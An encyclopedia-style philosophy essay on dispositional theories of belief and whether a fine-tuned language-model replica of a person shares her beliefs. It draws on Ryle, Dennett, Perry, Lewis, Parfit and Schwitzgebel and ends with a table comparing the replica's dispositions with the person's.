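# Dispositional theories of belief and whether a language-model replica shares a person's beliefs

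## Beliefs, dispositions and replicas

Dispositional theories of belief hold that believing something consists in being disposed to act, speak and react in certain ways. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six, for example, is disposed to hurry at half past five, to tell a friend who asks that it closes at six, and to feel or show surprise on finding it open at seven. On these theories, what goes on inside the believer matters only because it supports these dispositions.

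Language models have given the theory a new kind of case. A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on enormous quantities of it. Developers can prompt or train such a model to answer questions much as a particular real person would. Such a model is a replica, and the person it copies is the original. Companies already sell replicas of the dead to grieving families, and bioethicists have proposed replicas that would infer which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) survey these uses in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* and object to the popular name "digital twin" because it implies a closer likeness than the systems achieve.

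On a dispositional theory, to believe something is to be disposed to respond in certain ways. If a language-model replica responds as the original person does, it seems to follow that the replica shares that person's beliefs. Whether this follows depends on what philosophers mean by a belief and a disposition, and on what exactly the model copies from the person.

### Belief as an attitude to a proposition

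In everyday English, "I believe" often signals religious conviction or a degree of doubt. Philosophers use "belief" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it, roughly, as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. In this sense, people believe many mundane things, such as that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk.

Most philosophers consider belief a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition. If Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, a second person doubts it and a third fears it, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition.

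It follows that two people share a belief whenever both believe the same proposition. Annoni and colleagues illustrate two senses of "same" with two children who have the same bicycle, meaning two bicycles of one kind, and the same mother, meaning one person. People share beliefs in the first sense. Whether a replica shares its original's beliefs is therefore a separate question from whether the replica is that person or whether she survives in it.

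Philosophers disagree about how much else two believers must have in common to share a belief. Suppose that Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish, but Ani also believes, wrongly, that whales are fish. Atomists hold that the two have exactly the same belief about salmon. Holists hold that a belief's content depends on a wide range of related beliefs, and conclude that two people will rarely believe exactly the same thing. If the holists are right, a replica that differs from its original on related questions cannot share her belief exactly, but neither can her colleagues or her sister, so holism creates no special problem for replicas.

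Philosophers also distinguish occurrent beliefs, which a person is thinking of now, from dispositional or standing beliefs, which she holds without thinking of them. Harry, for example, thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently when the thought comes to mind, and only dispositionally the rest of the time, including while he sleeps. Nearly all of anyone's beliefs are standing beliefs at any given moment. Whether a replica believes something is also mostly a question about standing belief, since the model computes nothing between queries.

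One can accept that Harry has his belief dispositionally while he sleeps and still reject the dispositional theory of belief. Someone who thinks that beliefs are records in memory will say that Harry has the record all night and retrieves it when he walks past a tie shop. A strict dispositionalist may deny that the thought he has there is a belief, and say that it is one of the things the belief leads him to do.

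### Fragile glass and thin ice

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. A wine glass that never breaks is still fragile, because it would break if somebody dropped it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives a general form: if condition C holds, then object O will, or is likely to, enter state S. He calls the arrival of the condition the trigger and the resulting state the manifestation. For the solubility of salt, the trigger is contact with water and the manifestation is dissolving. People have dispositions in the same sense. Carlos can be disposed to get angry if his car fails to start today, even if the car starts.

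The phrase "or is likely to" matters, because it lets in tendencies that show themselves only most of the time.

Even a full account of the word "fragile" needs many "if" statements, because, as *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions* points out, the stresses that test paper and bridges differ from those that test wine glasses. Gilbert Ryle (1949) emphasized this kind of variety in *The Concept of Mind*. He thought that some dispositions run on a single track. A smoker, for example, is someone prone to fill and light a pipe when the occasion allows. Other dispositions show themselves in indefinitely many ways. A hard object resists pressure, but it also rings when struck, hurts when it hits us and makes rubber balls bounce. Ryle also used the example of Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen could not convey Elizabeth's particular pride by naming one reaction to one sort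 of situation, and had to show her acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in a great many situations.

Ryle holds that a belief is a many-sided disposition. A skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it, and draws consequences, for instance that the children should stay off. He also skates warily, shudders, and imagines what might happen. On Ryle's account, the belief is the general tendency that all of these express, rather than any one of them. The skater could lack one or two of them, perhaps because he is too proud to shudder, and we would still not doubt that he believes the ice is thin.

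Ryle was arguing against the view that someone who believes the earth is round must from time to time perform a special inner act of asserting it to himself. He replied that people do not go about repeating such statements, and that even if they did, the repetition would not settle whether they believed them. We would still want to find them inferring, imagining, saying and doing many other things that fit the belief. Ryle's second skater tells himself and others that the ice will bear, but he keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and watches the life-belts. His conduct shows that he has doubts, even though he insists the ice is safe.

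The dispositional profile for a belief is the whole cluster of dispositions characteristic of someone who holds it. Schwitzgebel, who built his own theory on Ryle's, sorts these into dispositions to behave, to think and to have conscious experiences. A verbal disposition is a disposition to produce certain words in response to certain words or situations. The profile for the thin-ice belief includes several verbal dispositions and many nonverbal ones.

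### Three families of theory

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have enough of the right dispositions. The Stanford encyclopedia entry illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. We know almost nothing about what goes on inside his head, but it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, because he is disposed to do and say everything that someone with that belief would. Dispositionalists disagree about which dispositions count. Some include only dispositions to outward behaviour, perhaps along with dispositions to draw inferences, while others, including Schwitzgebel, also count dispositions to have private feelings and silent thoughts.

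Interpretivists (also called interpretationists) also look to patterns of behaviour, but they explain belief through the way people make sense of one another. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can apply physical law, as when predicting a diver's path to the water. One can rely on what a thing's parts are for, as when predicting that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Or one can take what Dennett called the intentional stance, attributing beliefs and desires to the thing and expecting it to act rationally in the light of them. When Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food, the assumption that she believes a hurricane may be coming explains what these actions have in common, which no calculation about the movements of her limbs would reveal. For Dennett, having the belief is behaving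 in a pattern that such an attribution captures simply and fairly accurately. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretivist, imagined an observer trying to work out a stranger's unknown language from what the stranger says and does. The observer could succeed only by also attributing beliefs and desires to the stranger. On this view, a believer is a being whom such an observer could in principle interpret.

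Representationalists hold that believing something involves having a representation of it in the mind. When Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, a representation with that content enters Kai's memory. It stays there unused until Kai mentions the fact to a daughter, and it is part of what causes the remark. Having the representation is not enough for belief, since one can also imagine or suppose that snails are hermaphrodites. The representation must also be available for drawing conclusions and for planning. Jerry Fodor, an influential defender of the view, thought that these representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought", and philosophers speak loosely of such a sentence being in someone's "belief box". Others think that the representations are more like maps. According to the Stanford entry, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representationalist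 picture, though they dispute the details.

Some writers group dispositionalism and interpretivism under one name, superficialism, because both identify belief with patterns that creatures with very different internal structures could share. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares beliefs, understood this way, to personality traits, since a person can be extraverted without any single inner state that makes them so. Many philosophers also call themselves functionalists, meaning that they define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. That label does not settle which family of theories a philosopher accepts, since Fodor and Dennett have both used it for their own views.

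Older discussions of machines mostly concerned thermostats and chess computers, and philosophers tended to assume that only a very permissive dispositionalist would count them as literal believers. The cognitive science encyclopedia's entry ends by questioning whether this is true of language models, which might qualify under a wider range of theories if their inner representations are complex enough. So a representationalist need not rule out a replica in advance, though she will want to examine its inner representations before deciding.

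### How developers build a replica

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and computes again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For the reply "Yes, it is" to some question, leaving out the punctuation,

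P(Yes it is | question) = P(Yes | question) × P(it | question, Yes) × P(is | question, Yes it),

where the bar means "given that this text came before".

A general model of this kind has no particular person to copy. Developers usually start with an instruction that tells it what role to play, then supply the person's records in one or more of three ways. The simplest is to paste records such as interviews, letters or survey answers into the prompt before each question, which shifts the probabilities of what follows. If the records are too long for that, developers can use retrieval, in which a program searches them for the passages most relevant to each question and adds those to the prompt. Fine-tuning, unlike the other two methods, changes the model's parameters. It continues the training on the person's own messages, essays or transcripts until the model's predictions move towards the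 way she writes. Annoni and colleagues describe retrieval as the way to ground answers in the records, and fine-tuning as the way to pick up tone, style and preferences.

When a replica's records don't cover a question, the general model fills the gap. Annoni and colleagues imagine somebody asking a replica of the philosopher and keen photographer Derek Parfit for his favourite place to take pictures. If its data neither contain nor imply the answer, the replica will either say it doesn't know or offer a plausible guess based on other people's writing. The records also stop at some date, while the person's beliefs continue to change. For these and other reasons, existing replicas only partly match the people they are based on.

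All three methods work on the probability that certain words will follow certain other words. That probability neatly fits Schwitzgebel's general form for a disposition. The condition is that a certain text has come before, the trigger is the arrival of that text, and the manifestation is the reply. Suppose a replica gives the word "Yes" a probability of 0.95 after a particular question. If the program samples directly from the model's probabilities, and a thousand users each ask that question in a fresh conversation, about 950 of the replies will begin with "Yes". The replica has this disposition before anybody asks the question, just as glass is fragile before anything hits it.

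A developer directly copies only a person's verbal dispositions. The training data is narrower still, because it includes only what she wrote down or said while being recorded. It omits her unspoken thoughts and anything she did that left no trace in text. The model may also acquire other dispositions, since learning to continue her arguments may require learning something about how she draws conclusions. But the training procedure measures success only by the words.

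Suppose a woman believes that free will is compatible with determinism, meaning that people can act freely even if earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything they do. She has defended this view in print for twenty years. She also blames a friend for breaking a promise without first asking whether his upbringing made it inevitable, and she is not alarmed to read that brain activity precedes our conscious decisions. A developer fine-tunes a model on her articles and letters. Whenever anyone asks the resulting replica whether free will and determinism are compatible, it says they are, in words she would endorse. Does the replica believe it?

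## The argument from matched dispositions to shared beliefs

A dispositionalist can argue that a language-model replica of a person, Ruth, shares her beliefs. Let p be any proposition Ruth believes, such as that free will is compatible with determinism.

1. To believe that p is to have the dispositional profile for p.
2. Ruth, the original, has the profile for p.
3. The replica matches Ruth in every disposition that the profile for p contains.
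4. So the replica believes that p.
5. So, for everything that Ruth believes, the replica believes it too.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusions must be true if its premises are. If Ruth has the profile and the replica matches her in every disposition the profile contains, then the replica has the profile too. By the first premise, having the profile is all there is to believing that p, so the replica believes that p. Step 5 extends this to any other proposition Ruth believes, provided that the replica matches her in the relevant dispositions too, because the reasoning doesn't depend on p being about free will. If the replica matched her only on free will, the argument would establish step 4 for that one belief but would not establish step 5.

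Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise. Representationalists reject the first because they think belief also involves an inner representation with the right role. Someone who has talked to a bad replica may accept the first premise and doubt the third. The second is harder to doubt in Ruth's case because her conduct fits her words.

When the match is total, step 4 adds hardly anything to the premises. If two wine glasses would break under exactly the same knocks and one is fragile, the other is too. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel imagines an entity made of solid balsa wood that would always outwardly act and react just like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. On a purely behavioural theory, and on Dennett's and Davidson's interpretivism, this entity necessarily has that belief. Schwitzgebel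 presumes that no such thing is physically possible, but the example concerns what these theories mean by "belief", which rules out a perfect outward match without the belief. His own theory would also require the wood to feel revulsion.

Some readers will find it absurd that a piece of wood could have beliefs. If they are right, this counts against the first premise, since the rest of the argument is logic. A defender can reply that we tend to picture an ordinary block of wood. The wood in the example refuses to put on the dungarees, thinks less of a friend's taste when the friend buys a pair, and gives its reasons when asked.

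Ruth's replica, however, only produces words. The most we could hope for from it is a weaker version of the third premise:

3a. The replica matches Ruth in every *verbal* disposition that the profile for p contains.

Step 4 no longer follows, because the profile for Ruth's belief also includes dispositions such as blaming a friend for a broken promise without first looking into his upbringing. To make the argument valid again we need another premise:

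3b. Anything with all the verbal dispositions in the profile for p has enough of the profile to believe that p.

Behaviourists could take either side on whether a purely text-based model can have beliefs. As Schwitzgebel points out, if belief requires dispositions to bodily action in the world we share, a robot might have beliefs but a text-based model never could. If dispositions to use language are enough, a text-based model could have them too. Premise 3b also needs careful wording. Ryle's second skater says that the ice will bear his weight but keeps to the edge of the pond. If he said so in every conversation, 3b would imply that he believes it, which seems wrong. A defender could limit the premise to things that only produce words, since they have no other conduct that could contradict what they say.

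### Kinds of match

Two things can match over a wide or a narrow range of circumstances, and closely or loosely. Some notation helps to keep these apart. Let P_O(r | c) be the probability that the original would give response r in circumstance c, and let P_R(r | c) be the same probability for the replica. The replica matches the original over a range of circumstances C, to within a margin ε, if

|P_O(r | c) − P_R(r | c)| ≤ ε for every c in C and every response r.

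In a total match, ε is zero and C includes every circumstance in which the profile could show itself. Verbal matches limit c to situations that a text can present and r to replies in words.

Developers can check only a small part of this. Ruth's records cover the questions people happened to ask her, and she usually answered each one once. A replica that gives the recorded answer matches one sample of P_O in one circumstance. We can't tell from that match what she would have said if a student had put the question differently, or after she had read a new objection.

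The third premise covers all these cases that never came up, which nobody can list in advance. Schwitzgebel makes this point about the dungarees. Someone who thinks them hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but might choose them to put off an unwanted suitor. On his view, having the belief consists partly in being disposed to make that choice. Ruth might likewise argue for an hour that free will and determinism are *in*compatible, to help a student rehearse for a debate. A replica that kept defending compatibility even then would agree with everything she published but lack one of her dispositions.

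How well the replica matches also depends on what we count as the same response. Suppose that, when asked, Ruth says "They're compatible" 60 per cent of the time and "There's no conflict between them" the other 40 per cent, while the replica does the reverse. If r is an exact form of words, their probabilities differ by 0.2 for each reply. If r is "says that free will and determinism are compatible", they don't differ at all. Belief is an attitude to a proposition, so the argument depends on sameness of content. The same words can also express different propositions. In 2019 Ruth wrote to a friend, "My daughter starts university this year." A replica that repeats the sentence in 2026 makes a different claim. Fine-tuning works directly on wording, and any match in content is a by-product.

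It also matters whether we are asking about one belief or all of them. What even a single belief disposes someone to conclude depends on their other beliefs. Ruth thinks that free will is compatible with determinism and that people can't deserve blame without free will, so she is disposed to conclude that determinism doesn't abolish blame. A colleague who agrees with her about free will but has no opinion about blame won't draw that conclusion. The colleague still believes that free will and determinism are compatible, because the profile of that belief is a disposition to draw whatever follows from it together with one's other beliefs.

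So matching Ruth is only one way to get the profile. Like her colleague, a replica can share her belief about free will without matching her in every detail, so even a mediocre replica might share many of her beliefs. But a very good average match doesn't guarantee that a replica shares any particular belief. A replica that responded as Ruth would in 95 per cent of circumstances might respond differently to exactly the questions that matter for one of her beliefs, and so lack that belief.

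The argument supports the conditional claim that if a replica matched Ruth in every disposition, it would believe what she believes. Errors in existing replicas don't refute this claim, because it is about an ideal replica. Showing that an existing replica, such as one a grieving family has bought, shares a person's beliefs also requires measuring whether its dispositions match that person's.

### Two believers, one type of belief

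Two people who share a belief each have their own, as two children can each have a bicycle of the same model. Philosophers call the two beliefs tokens of one type.

Ruth and the replica have separate states. If Ruth changes her mind about free will tonight, the replica will still give her old answer tomorrow, and if the company deletes the replica, Ruth will still have her opinion. Sharing a belief means that these states are of the same type and have the same content. In this sense, Ruth already shares her belief about free will with thousands of people she has never met, so sharing one belief with a replica would not connect her to the replica in any special way. Sharing all her beliefs with it would at least be unusual, since no two people agree about everything.

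It is fairly easy to say what having the same content means for a belief about free will, because the proposition is the same no matter who believes it. (A replica has a different causal history from Ruth, and whether its words refer to the same things as hers is a separate question.) It is harder to say for Ruth's many beliefs about herself.

### "I was born in Boston"

Ruth was born in Boston and says so when asked. Her replica, when asked, also says "I was born in Boston." Does the replica share her belief, and is the belief true?

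The philosopher John Perry described a human version of the problem in *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977). He imagines David Hume alone in his study in 1775, thinking "I wrote the *Treatise*." He also imagines Heimson, who is a bit crazy and takes himself to be Hume, sitting in his own study and thinking the same words. Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, however much Heimson's inner life resembles Hume's at that moment. If they both believed the same proposition, they would both be right or both be wrong.

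Replacing "I" with a name or a description does not avoid the difficulty, as a second example shows. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart only when he came to believe what he would express as "*I* am making a mess". If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he might even have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept on walking.

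Perry concludes that we have to separate what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which is why we can expect all of them to check their carts. But each believes something different, because each belief is about a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes such a state as a function from the believer's situation to the proposition believed. For Ruth's sentence the function is

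f(x) = the proposition that x was born in Boston.

In this state, Ruth believes that Ruth was born in Boston, which is true, while the replica believes that the replica was born in Boston, which is false. On Perry's account, they share a belief state but not a belief.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, prefers to treat the objects of belief as properties that believers ascribe to themselves. To believe that snow is white is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where snow is white, and either everyone in a given world has that property or everyone lacks it. The property of being Hume is different, because Hume had it and Heimson does not. Both men ascribe it to themselves, so they believe the same thing, Hume truly and Heimson falsely. On this account Ruth and her replica do share a belief, because both ascribe to themselves the property of having been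 born in Boston, though only Ruth has it.

Lewis argues that we assign objects to beliefs to describe states of the head by their causes and effects. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. If we then said that the two men had different beliefs, our description would no longer pick out the states that do the causing. This suits the argument from matched dispositions, because a dispositional profile also classifies believers by how they respond. On Lewis's view of belief, steps 1 to 4 work for "I was born in Boston" as they do for free will, and the replica acquires a false belief. On Perry's view, step 5 fails as it stands, because a perfect match in dispositions would give the replica all of Ruth's belief states, but some of what it believed by being in those states would differ from what Ruth believes.

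The replica's belief that it was born in Boston is false, whatever its word "I" refers to. None of the candidates listed in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) was born there. They include the model itself (its architecture and trained parameters), the computational process that generates the text, and the model together with the stored state of one conversation.

The replica might instead use "I" as an actor does. An actor who says "I am Hamlet" on stage has no false belief about who he is. If the replica speaks in this way, "I was born in Boston" is a line in the part of Ruth that conveys something true about her, and the replica ascribes nothing to itself. Perry's test for belief states allows for this, because he counts a disposition to utter the sentence as one sign of being in the state, at least for "articulate sincere adults", and an actor on stage is not speaking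 sincerely.

We can tell the two cases apart by asking the replica whether it, the program, was born in Boston. If it answers that it is a program trained on Ruth's letters and that Ruth was born in Boston, it agrees with Ruth about every fact in the example but no longer matches her, since Ruth would never describe herself as a program. If it insists that it is Ruth and was born in Boston, it matches her but is as wrong as Heimson. A developer therefore has to choose between a replica that talks about itself exactly as Ruth talks about herself and one that says only true things about itself.

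On Lewis's account, perfectly matched believers can disagree. Two people who each think "I am the best chess player in this room" have the same belief, yet they disagree. *Shared indexical belief* raises the problem in general terms. We would like to say that two people completely agree about what the world is like when their beliefs have the same content, but we can't say this once we revise our account of content to accommodate first-person beliefs. The usual revisions don't offer another account of agreement.

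Some philosophers think this discussion rests on a mistake. According to de Ponte, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2013) maintain that there are no irreducibly first-person beliefs, and Perry replied to them in a 2019 book. If Cappelen and Dever are right, "I was born in Boston" expresses an ordinary belief about a particular thing. But we would still have to decide whether the replica's belief is about Ruth, and so true, or about the replica, and so false.

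First-person beliefs also cause a problem for a replica that matches only in words, because so much of their dispositional profile is bodily action. Perry describes a professor who has believed all morning that the department meeting starts at noon. He sits in his office until he comes to believe that it starts *now*, and then he gets up. A replica of the professor could write "I have to go, my meeting is starting" without going anywhere. Beliefs about the present also go out of date. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years in the same belief states he fell asleep in, so his beliefs are now mostly false, including the belief that he is a young man. A replica built from letters that stop in 2019 has much the same problem when it states its age.

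### Beliefs that "continue to be had"

Type-sharing requires no contact between the believers. Suppose a developer trains a model on the letters of an invented character and, by an extraordinary coincidence, the model matches Ruth. The numbered argument applies equally to this model and to her replica, so if it is sound, both believe what she believes. Schwitzgebel explicitly accepts that a believer's causal history doesn't matter, except where the right dispositions require a certain history. Yet only the replica seems to have gotten its beliefs from Ruth.

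This difference may matter for Karpus and Strasser (2025), who ask in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* whether an original in any sense continues to exist in her replica. They start from Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity. Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body, then builds an exact copy elsewhere. He argued that this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters in survival is psychological connectedness. A person is connected to her earlier self by many direct links, such as memories of what her earlier self experienced, and beliefs, desires or other psychological features that each "continues to be had". Connectedness comes in degrees because there can be more or fewer links.

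In Parfit's ordinary cases, one person keeps a belief over time. Karpus and Strasser suggest that similar connections could hold between two different beings if the psychological features of one are causally linked to those of the other, as when parents shape their children's beliefs or influencers shape their followers'. But causing someone's beliefs is not enough. If a student read Ruth's articles and became convinced that she was wrong, her beliefs would have influenced the student's without continuing in them. The second person has to adopt the belief sincerely. Karpus and Strasser also suggest, without working out the details, that the belief may have to come from the first person, directly or indirectly, so that someone who reached the same view independently would not count.

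If we accept the requirement, it divides an ordinary replica's beliefs into two kinds. The replica's view about free will comes from Ruth's articles and letters. But suppose that nothing in her records bears on whether fish feel pain. The general model draws on other people's writing instead, and the replica answers that they do, which happens to match Ruth's view. By the dispositional argument, the replica could share this belief with her, but it would not be a continuation of her belief because it did not come from her.

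Karpus and Strasser call a replica with no conscious experience a "zombie" replica, after the philosophers' term for a being that behaves as we do but lacks such experience. A zombie replica uses a large amount of information about the original's psychology to act as she would, as far as it can. Her beliefs and desires cause it to represent its surroundings in certain ways and to say certain things. They think an advanced chatbot tasked with representing a real person in conversation would be a good example. A fully-fledged replica, by contrast, would retain everything about the original's psychology, possibly including the capacity for experience, and they consider it as remote a prospect as teleportation.

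They leave open whether conscious experience is necessary for psychological connectedness. If it is, nothing of the original person continues in a zombie replica, however well it imitates her. If it is only one part of connectedness, a zombie replica could carry on at least a "sliver" of her, meaning a little of what makes her who she is but not enough to count as her survival. They note that Parfit did not settle the question. He wrote that any conscious being that can think about itself and its identity is a person, but it doesn't follow that every person is conscious. Either way, they expect a replica to be less connected to its original than a person is to herself at another time.

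Karpus and Strasser put "beliefs" and "desires" in quotation marks when they describe the zombie replica's states. A behavioural dispositionalist who thought a match in words was enough for belief could remove the quotation marks. Schwitzgebel would keep them for a replica without experience, because on his view it could at best be an in-between case of a believer.

Even if a zombie replica has no beliefs and no connection to its original, Karpus and Strasser think that it can pass her beliefs on to other people. A student who talks to Ruth's replica may come to agree sincerely that free will is compatible with determinism, and then a belief of Ruth's has reached a conscious person through the program. A book can do the same. They admit that this may sound "bonkers", since it suggests that a little of every religious founder lives on in the followers, and that a reader could take it as a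 reason to reject their starting point. They also point out that a book leaves readers to interpret its author's words, while a replica chooses its own words for each listener and so does part of the interpreting itself. The student may therefore come away with an argument that Ruth would have rejected.

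## Belief as a profile of behaviour, inference and experience

Whether a replica has the profile for one of Ruth's beliefs depends on what belongs in the profile. Schwitzgebel includes private experiences, which makes it much harder for a replica to qualify.

Schwitzgebel gives the example of Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. Joe is disposed to say so when asked, and to go to the fridge when he wants a beer. These are behavioural dispositions. He is also disposed to conclude that there is beer in the house, which is a cognitive disposition, meaning a disposition to enter another mental state. And he is disposed to think silently "there's beer in my fridge", and to feel surprise if he opens the door and finds none. Schwitzgebel calls these phenomenal dispositions, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences. Some dispositions are mixed. If the beer seems to have run out,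 Joe will search the shelves anxiously, which is partly behaviour and partly feeling.

A disposition belongs in the profile if people would regard it as characteristic of someone with the belief. This test works even for a belief nobody has considered before, such as Schwitzgebel's example that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, because we can easily say how someone who believed it would behave at the bowling alley. People will largely agree about the central dispositions and disagree about marginal ones. On this theory, a person believes something if they match the profile closely enough in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even feeling inward assent is not sufficient, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

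Personality traits work the same way. A hot-tempered man gets angry at minor provocations and cools off slowly after a fight, and knowing this about him is enough to know that he is hot-tempered. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) describes a man who believes he is God's gift to women. He expects women to welcome his advances and explains away their rejections. He might be an atheist who would never say to himself, "I am God's gift to women." It is hard to say whether this is a belief or a personality trait, as we would expect if the two have the same structure.

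### All else being equal

If Joe is stingy, he may tell a thirsty guest that he has no beer while still believing that there is beer in the fridge. The dispositions in a profile therefore hold only "all else being equal". Schwitzgebel compares them to the generalisation that traffic in Los Angeles slows around five o'clock on weekdays, which is true and useful even though it fails on holidays and would fail in a freak snowstorm. Joe is disposed to say that there is beer if he hears the question, understands the language, hasn't decided to lie, and so on. When one of these conditions fails, his not saying so is excused and does not count against his having the belief.

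One objection is that a defender of the theory could excuse any deviation from the profile. Schwitzgebel responds by looking at how far the deviation spreads. While Joe lies to his guest about having beer, he is still thinking about it, and he will fetch one when the guest leaves. If he denied having any without lying or misunderstanding the question, we would expect him to deviate in other ways too, and would conclude that he doesn't realise it is there. But Schwitzgebel doubts that we can turn this into a rule, and relies on practised judgement to decide which deviations to excuse. That is reasonable for people, whom we have been judging all our lives, but we have much less practice with language models.

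### In-between belief

Ellen studied Spanish for four years and cheerfully agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would withdraw the generalisation if she thought of that word, but she usually doesn't. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana, but she sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend. She is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit to her therapist that he smokes.

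Schwitzgebel holds that it is not quite right to say of either woman that she believes the proposition, or that she doesn't. These are in-between beliefs, which differ from uncertainty. Someone unsure about an election might be about 60 per cent confident in one candidate wherever we ask her, whereas Geraldine is quite confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning. How we should describe such people depends on what we want to know. We can say that Ellen believes the generalisation if we want to predict which side she would take in a debate about Spanish nouns, but we shouldn't if we want to predict her mistakes in conversation.

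Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all of Geraldine's dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes, though we can still investigate why she has those dispositions.

### The alien, "schmelief" and science

Schwitzgebel defends his theory on intuitive, pragmatic and scientific grounds. For the intuitive defence, he imagines an alien whose internal architecture is as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet, recoils, and exclaims something in its own language. In every other way, too, it acts, thinks and feels about them like a person who finds them hideous. He suggests that most of us would naturally say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

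Schwitzgebel also imagines the reverse. A 22nd-century brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's brain as a belief. But Andi would tell you that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper corrected her. Schwitzgebel thinks we would say that Andi doesn't believe the sentence, despite the scan.

An opponent can deny that Andi is possible, because storing a sentence as a belief may partly consist in being ready to assert it. In that case, the scanner has misread her. Schwitzgebel would then look for the widest gap such a theory allows between inner structure and outward pattern, and ask which of the two we would do better to follow. His bet is that we would do better to follow the pattern.

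A more serious limitation of the alien case for replicas is that the alien has feelings by stipulation. If we accept the intuition, a replica's unusual architecture doesn't stop it from having Ruth's beliefs, but the example leaves open whether a lack of experience would. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions probably differ about a being that behaves like us but has no experience at all.

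The pragmatic defence appeals to our reasons for caring what people believe. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons about them exactly as she does, but has a different inner architecture, so a philosopher who cares about architecture says that he only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and Schwitzgebel proposes "lululieve". We could use it to choose birthday presents for either of them, and apply it to new acquaintances without examining their brains. Everyone would come to use it, and he suggests that it is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

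One might object that doctors give different names to diseases with the same symptoms if they need different drugs, so perhaps Trina's and Jordan's states deserve different names too. The defender can reply that if evidence would change Trina's mind but not Jordan's, their dispositions differ and the example no longer applies. If only a surgeon could ever tell the two states apart, the distinction is useful to surgeons but need not be a difference in belief.

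A behavioural dispositionalist can run the same argument against the requirement of experience. Suppose Ruth believes that free will is compatible with determinism, while her replica, which has no experience, only schmelieves it. A student who wants help answering an objection needs a word for what Ruth and the replica have in common. Schwitzgebel concedes that he has "no strong objection" to a pragmatic defence of a purely behavioural theory, but he insists that we also care about what people silently think and feel. A friend who praised your new boyfriend's dungarees while inwardly wincing would not have the attitude you hoped for. Whether we care about this in a replica depends on what we want from it. The student may not care, but a son talking to a replica of his dead mother might care very much.

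In his scientific defence, Schwitzgebel answers critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who think that a scientific theory of belief should describe the underlying mechanisms. He replies that those would be the mechanisms of humans or mammals, and that an account of belief in general should not depend on such details. Psychologists can study extraversion, for example, without identifying it with any mechanism in the brain. This is a good reply to anyone who ties belief to neurons. It is less effective against a representationalist who requires only an inner state with the right content and role, because an alien or a computer program could have one. Whether such states explain things that dispositions can't is a separate dispute.

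### Ruth's replica, disposition by disposition

Suppose a company fine-tuned Ruth's replica on her articles and letters. The replica produces only text and keeps no record from one conversation to the next. The table below compares part of the profile for her belief about free will with the replica's dispositions.

| Disposition | Kind | In the replica |
|---|---|---|
| To say, when asked, that free will and determinism are compatible | Behavioural | Present |
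| To keep saying so when someone rewords the question or presses a bad objection | Behavioural | Unknown until someone tests it |
| To blame a friend for a broken promise without first looking into his upbringing | Behavioural | Absent, since it has no friends and can only write |
| To conclude that determinism doesn't abolish blame | Cognitive | Present, judging by what it writes |
| To remember a new conclusion and build on it next week | Cognitive | Absent, since it keeps no record |
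| To think silently "of course they're compatible" while reading an opponent's article | Phenomenal | Unknown, and absent if it has no experience |
| To feel calm on reading that brain activity precedes our conscious decisions | Phenomenal | Unknown, and absent if it has no experience |

In the last row, Ruth reads news about neuroscience, understands what others find disturbing in it, and feels calm. A replica without experience will never be alarmed by neuroscience either, but only because it can't feel anything, so its lack of alarm doesn't show that it shares her belief.

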